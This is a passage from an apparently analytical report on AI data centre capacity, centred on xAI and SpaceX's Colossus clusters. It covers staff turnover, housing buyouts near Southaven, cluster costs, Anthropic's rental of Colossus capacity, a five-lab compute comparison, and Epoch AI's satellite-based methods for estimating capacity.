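That match is good evidence that the method works for coordination between machines. But the method can't find mistakes in GPU code or reproduce a cluster's physical behaviour. For example, emulation on CPUs would not have revealed the power-smoothing stall in Meta's later test.

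### Engineers who changed companies

In July 2025 two of xAI's infrastructure engineers, Uday Ruddarraju (also spelled Ruddaraju) and Mike Dalton, moved to OpenAI. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced their hiring along with that of David Lau from Tesla and Angela Fan from Meta. Ruddarraju had publicly confirmed his move. He and Dalton were expected to work on Stargate, the programme that includes the Abilene campus.

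Ruddarraju had been xAI's head of infrastructure engineering. Outlook Business' *Who Is Uday Ruddaraju?* reports that in July 2026 he became OpenAI's chief technology officer for computing. He said the work ahead would cover distributed software, hardware, manufacturing and data centre construction. Before xAI he had worked at eBay and at Robinhood, a share-trading app where Dalton had also worked. Neither company trains frontier models, but both run large computer systems that must not fail, and that experience evidently carried over to AI clusters.

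OpenAI hired other people with relevant experience from Musk's companies. Electrek reports that Adam Wilson moved from Meta to Tesla to lead the technical side of its training cluster in Texas, then left to run data centre design at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires xAI’s Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk’s Firm* (2025), Mike Liberatore spent only a few months as xAI's finance chief before OpenAI put him in charge of billions of dollars in infrastructure spending. He brought knowledge of how to finance a cluster, which builders need as much as technical knowledge.

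xAI's own leadership changed almost completely. Musk had founded the company with eleven others, and the engineer Kyle Kosic was the first of them to leave, in 2024. By the end of March 2026, the month after SpaceX's merger with xAI in February was complete, all eleven had gone. In April Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, became xAI's president, and its finance chief left.

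Meta's two main papers on its cluster give a rough idea of turnover among specialists. Together they name 56 people. Salpekar and colleagues list Kenny Yu at Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, and Sergey Edunov at Genesis Molecular AI, which works on drug discovery. Si and colleagues note that Yu and Greg Steinbrecher did their work while at Meta. So three of the 56, or about 5%, had apparently left by the time the papers appeared, and more may have left since.

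There is little reliable information on what infrastructure engineers earn. Taylor said some workers at Colossus had gone from food stamps to six-figure wages, but he could not name one when a local news outlet asked. The Decoder (2025), citing Wired, reported that Meta offered top AI researchers as much as $300 million over four years, but offers to research leaders are a poor guide to the pay of people who build networks or repair servers.

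### Do departures slow construction?

The departure of Ruddarraju and Dalton does not seem to have delayed xAI's next cluster, Colossus 2, which suggests that they were not indispensable. By 22 August 2025, some weeks after the two had left, the site had enough chillers for about 200 megawatts, according to a count by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They calculate that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, though chillers can be installed before the GPUs they cool.

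The departures in early 2026 had no visible effect on the pace of construction either. The second and third blocks of chips at Colossus 2 came online between early April and mid-June, just after the last of Musk's co-founders had left. But most of the co-founders were AI researchers, and the company had ordered the chips and planned the buildings long before they left. Satellite images can't show whether the software work suffered. A cluster can open on time and then lose much of its output to crashes that a more experienced team would have prevented.

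### Housing near Southaven

The shortage of electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople is harder to judge. SpaceX tried to buy nearby homes, which Knuhtsen and colleagues say were meant partly for construction workers. That could mean the area has too few workers, or too few places for them to live.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buying out 418 homes near flagship AI data center* relays a Guardian report that estate agents were going door to door in Colonial Hills, a neighbourhood about half a mile from the power plant. The mayor of Southaven said the homes would be for company staff. EconoTimes' *MZX Tech Home Offers Tie Southaven Buyouts to Noise-Claim Release* (2026) also describes the plan as housing for incoming employees, combined with measures against noise, and notes that the target of 418 homes is unconfirmed.

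The terms of the offers suggest that the noise lawsuit mattered at least as much as housing. Ireland (2026) reported in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* on a letter that limited the offers to residents who would not join the case. If xAI only needed worker housing, it would have no reason to set that condition or to concentrate on homes so close to a loud power plant.

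The scheme was also too small and too late to explain how SpaceX built so quickly. Only 18 owners had reportedly agreed to sell by late October, and The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI continues Southaven buying spree, but some homeowners feel 'lowballed' by offers* counted seven homes the company had acquired. At two workers per home, 18 homes would house 36 people, and all 418 would house about 840, a little more than a quarter of the local workforce. Musk wanted the Gun Range buildings in Southaven finished by the end of November, before most of these sales could have gone through. The homes may be more useful to the people who will run the campus afterwards.

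The amount of building is stronger evidence of pressure on the trades. Knuhtsen and colleagues count 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX data centres under construction at once, some of it at the company's Starbase site in Texas. The same crews can't do both jobs if the work in Memphis and Texas falls in the same month. In the advertisement for a mechanical construction manager in Memphis, applicants are asked to be willing to relocate to other US sites, so SpaceX probably expects to move some of its experienced managers around.

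SpaceX can afford to outbid other builders for workers. If each of the 3,000 people in Memphis cost $200,000 a year, which is deliberately high for many of the jobs, they would cost $600 million a year. Anthropic pays SpaceX about that much every two weeks. Doubling everyone's pay would add $50 million a month, while a month's delay at a one-gigawatt site could, by Cleanview's estimates, cost more than $800 million in revenue. A shortage of electricians would therefore probably delay less wealthy builders first, as their workers left for better-paying sites, and could slow the industry without visibly slowing Colossus.

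### Is expertise the bottleneck?

xAI built Colossus so quickly that people at OpenAI and elsewhere became anxious. Gardizy reports in The Information that employees of a competing data centre company flew over the site in a propeller plane to photograph it. From the air they could see the building, the cooling equipment and the generators, which are also the parts that a rival can most easily copy by hiring the same contractors.

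Companies have published a surprising amount about the software that runs their clusters. Si and colleagues released the code of NCCLX, Meta's communication library, with a long description. For models that are ready to launch, Meta often has software choose the best communication method automatically, so users don't need to know all the trade-offs. ByteDance has described its recovery system in detail, and OpenAI and its partners have published the specification of their network. Nvidia and Supermicro sell products based on much of this experience to anyone who can pay.

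AI coding agents should lower the barrier further, especially for problems with a reliable test that needs little compute, such as the one Meta's emulator provides. An agent could change the code that decides which replicas are healthy, run it on CPUs and see at once whether the 9-second delay has shrunk. Agents can also search logs from thousands of machines much faster than people can. They are less useful when a fault appears only on a full cluster and every attempt to reproduce it ties up 100,000 GPUs, and they can't do physical work such as installing electrical transformers.

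Using published code also takes judgement. Meta designed NCCLX for its own switches and ways of splitting up a model, so a company with a different network would have to work out which settings still make sense. That explains why OpenAI hired people who had done the job before, even though much of the knowledge was public.

Expertise seems to affect how well a cluster runs more than whether a rich company can build one. The best-documented delays at Colossus and Abilene involved grid connections, power equipment and cooling. Knuhtsen and colleagues also see a power shortfall at Musk's planned sites, with just over 8 gigawatts identified for more than 9 gigawatts of data centres. Shortages of skilled people may have contributed to some of the delays, since installing a substation also takes electricians, but the companies don't specifically cite them as a cause.

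A newcomer would have the most trouble finding people who have kept a training run going on 100,000 GPUs. Engineers can learn a good deal from papers, emulators and clusters of 10,000 GPUs, but the last faults, such as Meta's power-smoothing stall, appeared only when the whole machine was running. Only a few companies own a machine that large for engineers to learn on.

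## Which companies can train frontier models

A company can train on a cluster it doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but their AI labs share them with cloud customers and the companies' other products. SpaceX now rents out a large part of the Memphis clusters it owns.

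### Owning, renting and finding a partner

A company that owns its cluster decides what runs on the chips and avoids paying a supplier's profit margin. It also has to raise the money in advance, and it takes the loss if the chips sit idle. Renting shifts most of that burden to the supplier, but suppliers want long commitments, which limit the renter's flexibility. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for capacity, even if it doesn't use it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time.

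Renting also makes a company dependent on its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic and customers for its models, but they also compete with it using models of their own. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from what it orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic's main protection is software that took years to build and spreads work over four kinds of chip from different suppliers.

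The third way is to have partners pay for a site that the AI company largely controls. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. It expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Broadcom, which works with Google on its chips, could provide $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, describes a site in Louisiana that involves several companies. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centres, is building the campus. Another company, Fluidstack, will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply Google's TPU chips.

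### What a cluster costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost of a large AI site at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion covers items such as the building, power equipment and cooling. The cost is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because the servers use only part of that power. The table applies these rates to three sizes of site.

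| Site | Server power | Computing hardware | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 GB200s, the first block at Colossus 2 | 210 MW | $6.3 billion | $2.9 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 1 GW for the whole facility | about 680 MW | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| 1 GW for the servers alone | 1,000 MW | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |

In its profile of Colossus 2, Epoch AI puts the cost of the first block at $9.1 billion, almost the same as the figure in the table. That is about $83,000 per GPU, compared with $53,000 per H100 at the first Colossus. But a Blackwell GPU does two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the cost per H100-equivalent fell to about $33,000.

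In the best-documented rental deal, Anthropic agreed in mid-2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs of mixed types, or roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour. At this rate, a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $1.1 billion, far less than buying the cluster. But few suppliers would rent out 100,000 GPUs for only 90 days, and a company that wants to compete has to pay for much more than one run.

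### The final run is a small part of the bill

A large training run, which can take months, competes with other work for a cluster's chips. Researchers test ideas on smaller models before they commit to a large run. After the run, they teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. This stage, called post-training, often involves having the model produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. The finished model then needs chips for inference for as long as people use it.

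According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so a run on 100,000 would have used less than 6% of them. At SpaceX's rate, such a run would cost $1.1 billion, about 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026.

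Chips can't serve customers while they are being used for training. Parekh cites estimates that the Louisiana site, with 245 megawatts of usable computing, could bring Anthropic $1.3 billion a month in revenue if all of it went to inference, while leasing the chips might cost $200 million a month. Three months of training there would therefore cost $600 million in rent and up to $3.9 billion in lost sales, if customers would have used the site's full capacity. Even so, Anthropic projected that it would spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026.

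That plan left Anthropic short of chips when demand jumped. The company had prepared for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic limited customers' usage and looked for computing capacity that was already running.

### The Colossus tenancies

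Anthropic turned to a competitor, SpaceX, for computing capacity. On 6 May 2026 it announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs, within the month (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, on most paid plans. The agreement has since grown considerably. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies described it to investors.

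| Date | Source | Capacity | Monthly fee | Either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not stated | Not stated |
| 12 June | SpaceX's prospectus | About 325,000 GPUs at both sites | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's S-1 | Not stated | About $3.1 billion from December | From January and March 2027 |

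The June terms were worth about $45 billion through May 2029. The October terms are worth up to $120.5 billion and also run into 2029, though Anthropic could be out of both agreements by the end of May 2027.

In April 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic came to Colossus, SpaceX agreed to give Cursor GPU capacity there and work with it on Grok and possibly new models. In return, SpaceX received the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and would have owed it $10 billion in fees if it decided not to. SpaceX has since gone ahead with the purchase. Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026) reported that in September SpaceX's finance chief put total rental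 income at $41.1 billion a year, after a new contract worth $1.11 billion a month with a customer the report didn't identify.

### Why rent Colossus to a rival?

SpaceX told investors that the Anthropic agreements let it "monetize unused compute capacity". In *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Ji reports Musk's explanation that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. The timing supports this, since the second block of chips at Colossus 2 was running by early April, a month before the deal, and gave that site about twice the computing capacity of Colossus 1.

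Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean firm, think xAI's older cluster, Colossus 1, was badly suited to training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* summarises their argument. The cluster contains about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, and in synchronous training the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Inference doesn't need that kind of synchronisation, so Anthropic could use the whole cluster.

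Mixing chip types does slow the cluster, but only a little. By Mirae's count, the cluster has the capacity of about 250,000 H100s. If every GB200 worked only as fast as an H100, it would perform like 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12%. Engineers could avoid this loss by running a separate job on the newest chips. The headline's claim that Colossus 1 "couldn't be used to train Grok" is wrong, since xAI trained Grok models there and in early 2025 reported jobs there on more than 150,000 GPUs.

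Weak demand for Grok explains more. A company with plenty of users can start using old chips for inference within weeks, as Anthropic did. SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, while Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion. Dividing each company's computing capacity at the end of 2025 by its number of users gives SpaceXAI about three times as much per user as OpenAI. The two companies may count users differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

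Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that some engineers at Musk's own SpaceX were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and that some staff in the AI division used Anthropic's Claude for coding. Electrek reports that Tesla later limited each employee's AI spending to $200 a week but exempted Grok, and that Musk then sent staff a memo asking them to switch to Grok when possible, citing its lower cost.

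Musk says in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that SpaceX asked for the short contract because it might need the computing back, which would suggest that demand was not the problem. But by October, SpaceX had accepted a longer period without an exit and agreed to rent Anthropic much more computing. It probably would not have done that if it expected Grok to need the chips soon.

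Renting out computing power has become a good reason in itself to build a cluster. SpaceX's AI unit made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it made its first profit, on revenue of $7.6 billion, more than the Starlink satellite business brought in (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter, about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue.

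At Epoch AI's prices, the 325,000 GPUs that Anthropic rented in June and their buildings cost about $21 billion. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month would cover that in about 17 months, not counting electricity and staff. That is a very good return on equipment that should last several years. Morningstar calculated that SpaceX recovers its investment in under a month, but it used the deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt, which leaves out the chips.

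SpaceX's reasons for renting out computing have probably changed. In May it had more than Grok's users and researchers could use, and a tenant that needed computing quickly. By autumn it was building for tenants. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX has raised its plan for 2027 from 10 gigawatts to about 13, roughly as much data centre capacity as Google has ever built, and they expect it to rent out one of the planned Texas sites. This is risky because a single customer provides most of the income and can leave in spring 2027. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers because computing is so scarce, but that is true only as long as the shortage lasts.

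### Where the 11% figure comes from

Many articles about the deal say that Musk's company was using only 11% of its GPUs. The number comes from an internal memo that Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* first reported in April 2026. A person who had seen the data then told The Information that the company's model FLOPs utilisation had been about 11% in recent weeks, across around 500,000 GPUs.

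The 11% figure measures how much of the chips' peak speed goes into useful arithmetic, so it could be that low even if all 500,000 GPUs were running jobs.

Two later articles changed the meaning of the 11% figure. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, presented it as the share of GPUs in use. Tom's Hardware applied it to Colossus 1 and blamed the low utilisation on the cluster's mixture of chips, although the memo covered more than twice as many GPUs as Colossus 1 contains. By Mirae's breakdown, the mixture would lower utilisation only from a normal 40% to about 35%.

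A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most competitors find it hard to pass 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". But nobody has published how the memo's figure was calculated. If it was based on the 8-bit peak, 11% would equal 22% of the 16-bit peak. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 gives 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak. If the memo's figure is an average over the whole fleet, it also includes chips that sat idle between experiments, while Meta's figures are for a single well-tuned run. The low figure is still good evidence of waste, but the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks.

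If the comparison is roughly right, the waste was very expensive, because 500,000 GPUs at 11% utilization do only as much useful work as about 138,000 at 40%. Better software could have given the company as much extra computing power as several new clusters the size of the first Colossus.

### Five companies compared

Epoch AI estimates how much computing five leading developers used at the end of 2025, including what they rented. It is 90% confident that the true figures lie within the ranges shown. The site figures are for late November 2026 and come from Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres.

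| Company | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Range | Main source of capacity | Largest site in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents | Abilene, 824 MW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company owns | – |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents | New Carlisle, 1,037 MW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company owns | Prometheus, 676 MW |
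| SpaceXSI (then SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Owns | Colossus 2, 1,246 MW |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how much of each company's computing goes to its AI lab. OpenAI could rank above or below Google. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, even though it already owned two of the best-known clusters.

No equally careful comparison exists for late 2026, but the two renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both growing quickly. OpenAI reports that the power of its computing fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Tripling again would bring it to 5.7 at the end of 2026. Parekh cites a projection that Anthropic will grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. If both 2026 figures are right, Anthropic has nearly caught up with OpenAI within a year, though the figures may not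 count exactly the same equipment.

Anthropic has made large spending commitments to support this growth. According to Fortune, its filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. About half of that is due after 2030. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, while its revenue was running at a little over $65 billion a year at the end of July. It can meet these commitments if its sales keep growing quickly, but would be in serious trouble if they stopped growing.

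SpaceXSI's position depends on how much computing capacity it has kept for itself. In late November, its two Memphis sites had the capacity of about 1.75 million H100s, as much as OpenAI used worldwide a year earlier. The 325,000 GPUs in the June agreement came to roughly 520,000 H100-equivalents, if they included everything at Colossus 1. If Anthropic's higher fee from December buys capacity at the same price and in the same place, Anthropic will use about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or almost three-quarters of the total. Google, Cursor and SpaceXSI's own researchers would then share the rest. The price may well have risen, in which case Anthropic's share is smaller. Even so, SpaceXSI could easily have less computing for its own models than any of its four main rivals, despite owning the world's largest AI data centre.

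Google and Meta run less risk of a landlord taking back their computing capacity, and both are building on a larger scale. Epoch AI lists a planned Google site with 2.0 million H100-equivalents for October 2027 and a Meta site with 3.7 million for the start of 2028. Yet Google also rents from SpaceX, so it evidently can't build fast enough, even with perhaps the largest supply of its own chips.

### Does capacity decide who leads?

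The simplest argument that computing capacity matters is the record of who has succeeded. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three companies that had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025. All five companies in the table had at least six times the capacity of the original Colossus, and no developer with much less has produced the leading model. A Pentagon official's sworn statement in the Southaven turbine case also supports this argument. The official counted only four proprietary frontier models, including Grok, that could support national security work.

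More computing power also lets a lab test more ideas at once, train a larger model and still serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at the same time, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

But the count can't show whether computing capacity led to success or followed it. Anthropic had about a third less capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and demand for its models still exceeded what it could supply. That demand came before the SpaceX deal, and the revenue helped pay for the capacity. Leading companies can raise money and rent chips more easily, so they would gain capacity even if it had contributed little to their success.

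Grok's position is roughly what one would expect if computing capacity matters, though Grok is usually cited as a counterexample. In September 2025 The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* relayed a forecast that the new site would give xAI more computing capacity than either rival within weeks. Grok still fell behind in coding, and in March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around". This would be strong evidence against the importance of capacity if the forecast had come true, but Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI ended 2025 with about half as much computing capacity as Anthropic, despite its very large site.

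Meta is a better counterexample. Its lab had nearly a million H100-equivalents, only a sixth less than Anthropic by the central estimates, and the ranges overlap so much that Meta may have had more. Meta also has some of the best published engineering work on very large clusters, but its models are not among the strongest three. Much of the difference between the two companies must come from something other than the number of chips, and research skill and choice of products are obvious candidates.

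The world's total supply of chips doesn't keep other companies out either. The five totals add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI counted as delivered worldwide when it launched its data centre hub. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also concludes that most AI computing probably goes to users other than frontier labs. A newcomer would have to outbid those users for long enough to build a good model and find customers for it.

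### Reaching the frontier and following it

Companies that follow the leaders need much less computing power. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and trail the leaders by some months. Chinese sites have been far smaller. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, when New Carlisle already had at least 300,000. A Chinese developer can combine several sites or rent computing abroad, so it isn't limited to what one site provides, but the contrast still suggests that a company can stay close behind without a cluster like Colossus 2.

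A company following the leader can learn from published papers and the behaviour of the leader's model that an ability is possible, and often roughly how to achieve it. It can therefore skip many of the leader's failed experiments, which probably cost more than the final training run. It can also train on answers from the leader's model, if it can get enough of them.

Falling costs also help companies that trail the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a result that a leader achieves today would cost less than a third as much in six months and about a hundredth as much in 21 months. The estimate covers the cost of running a model on a test, not of training one. Some of the same improvements, such as better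 chips and more efficient models, also make training cheaper, though perhaps not at the same rate.

Falling costs do not let followers overtake the leaders, because the leaders benefit from the same improvements and spend the savings on harder problems. Being first has therefore become more expensive, even as the cost of reaching any given level of ability has fallen. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing in both 2024 and 2025, for a 17-fold increase over the two years. A company could plausibly match last year's best model with rented chips and a budget in the hundreds of millions or low billions of dollars. To build next year's best model, it would have to compete with rivals that each spend tens of billions a year. Meta and SpaceXSI show that it could spend nearly as much and still come fourth or fifth.

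## Estimating and forecasting capacity from outside

Operators rarely publish how many chips are running at a site, so most capacity figures for Colossus 2 and its rivals are outsiders' estimates. The chips are indoors, but their cooling equipment is too large to hide. Epoch AI publishes its estimates and method, while SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to read the satellite images. Other researchers can therefore check Epoch AI's arithmetic more easily than its counts of cooling fans.

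### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI follows roughly the same steps for every site:

1. Researchers find the site through news reports, permits or company announcements. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. They check that it is an AI data centre. A warehouse can look similar from above, but it doesn't combine large outdoor cooling units with rows of backup generators and a substation.
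3. They date the construction. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they come often enough to show when crews clear the land and put up roofs. To count fans, the researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.
4. They estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove, using a statistical model that relates the number and size of fans to the specifications of hundreds of products. This gives the IT power.
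5. They convert the IT power into chips. If the operator hasn't disclosed which chips it uses, they assume it installed what it had bought about three months earlier.

The last two steps use these formulas:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for other equipment)*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed their flow as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kilowatts of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, which gives a capacity of 212 megawatts.

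Documents provide some details that the images can't show. Air permits list backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches a site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites. When a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI can calculate their IT power and compare it with the site's cooling capacity. For Abilene, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

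### Where the estimates go wrong

Epoch AI says its model's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. That error is smaller than the uncertainty from cooling equipment alone, since the same unit can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI has a reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data.

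Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

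Generating capacity gives a looser estimate. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile with images from May 2026, lists about 1,300 megawatts of generating capacity at Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 490 megawatts in April and 946 in mid-June. Both firms can be right, because the generators also power the cooling and some are kept in reserve.

Other errors come from people who reuse the data. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map built on Epoch AI's figures, lists Abilene at 824 megawatts now and 1,154 planned. The larger number is exactly 1.4 times the smaller, so it almost certainly represents the same computing equipment with cooling and other overheads added, not an expansion. Figures can also be mislabeled. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, checked a think tank's figure of about 2 gigawatts of AI computing in "the EU"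 and found that nearly half of it was outside the EU, in Norway, Iceland, Britain and Switzerland.

Even a good estimate may be out of date. The current figure for Colossus 2 is based on images from 28 October 2026, but Epoch AI kept using its June figure until 27 November.

Adding up known sites also gives a poor estimate of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

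### Converting Colossus 2's megawatts

Epoch AI's 27 November estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. About three-quarters of the power figure is based on SpaceX's S-1, in which the company disclosed 440,000 GPUs with about 830 megawatts of server power, or 946 megawatts after adding 14% for other computing equipment. The last 220,000 of those GPUs were still a planned expansion in the filing, so Epoch AI checked for them in images from June. It found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about 900, which is close enough to 946 to suggest that the expansion had happened.

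The other 300 megawatts appeared between June and late October. Epoch AI's total matches what its standard conversion gives for Blackwell chips, with 1.2 kilowatts per chip and an overhead factor of 1.74:

*300,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 143,700 GPUs*

*143,700 × 2.527 ≈ 363,000 H100-equivalents*

The 440,000 disclosed GPUs are equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s, and the new chips bring the site's total to 1,475,000. If the new chips are GB300s that use as much power per chip as SpaceX reported for its first block of them, there are slightly fewer new chips, and the total falls by about 2%.

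Dividing 1,246 megawatts by 1.475 million H100-equivalents gives 0.84 kilowatts each, compared with about 1.5 kilowatts per H100 at the first Colossus. The older figure includes cooling and falls to 1.39 kilowatts without it. Newer chips explain the rest of the difference, since a Blackwell GPU does two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100 with only about 50% more power.

How much computing capacity a data center gets from its power depends heavily on its chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of IT power for AI but only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

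| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | H100 | 139 | 100,000 | 1.39 |
| Colossus 1, 2026 | H100, H200, Blackwell | 340 | 276,000 | 1.23 |
| New Carlisle | Mostly Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 | Blackwell | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Abilene | Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | Up to 286 | About 80,000–100,000 | Up to 2.8–3.7 |

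An analyst who assumed Nvidia's newest chips at Horinger would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of three or four.

### Two forecasts for the same site

On 6 December 2026 Musk quoted a post with Epoch AI's figure of 1,246 megawatts and wrote that Colossus 2 "will be ~double that number within ~30 days", or about 2,490 megawatts by early January 2027. According to Winer, Epoch AI projects 1,776 megawatts for the first quarter of 2027.

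Epoch AI builds such forecasts from what is visible at a site or planned for it. In August it projected 1,531 megawatts for February, based on a third building, three more cooling arrays like the existing ones and enough mobile coolers to supply the remaining cooling. It has since raised the figure by 16%.

Musk's figure would take about 1.17 million GPUs, close to the 1.21 million he had already scheduled for the end of December in a September post, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克放话* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). But the site would have to add about 18 megawatts a day between the October images and early January, compared with 6.5 a day during its fastest known period of growth, from April to June 2026. Power would also be tight. The 69 temporary turbines and "almost a gigawatt" from TVA would supply about 2,800 megawatts, enough for the computers and light winter cooling, but only if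 SpaceX kept all those turbines running.

In his earlier statements, Musk usually predicted correctly how the site would develop but gave dates that were too early. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported on two of the claims in the table.

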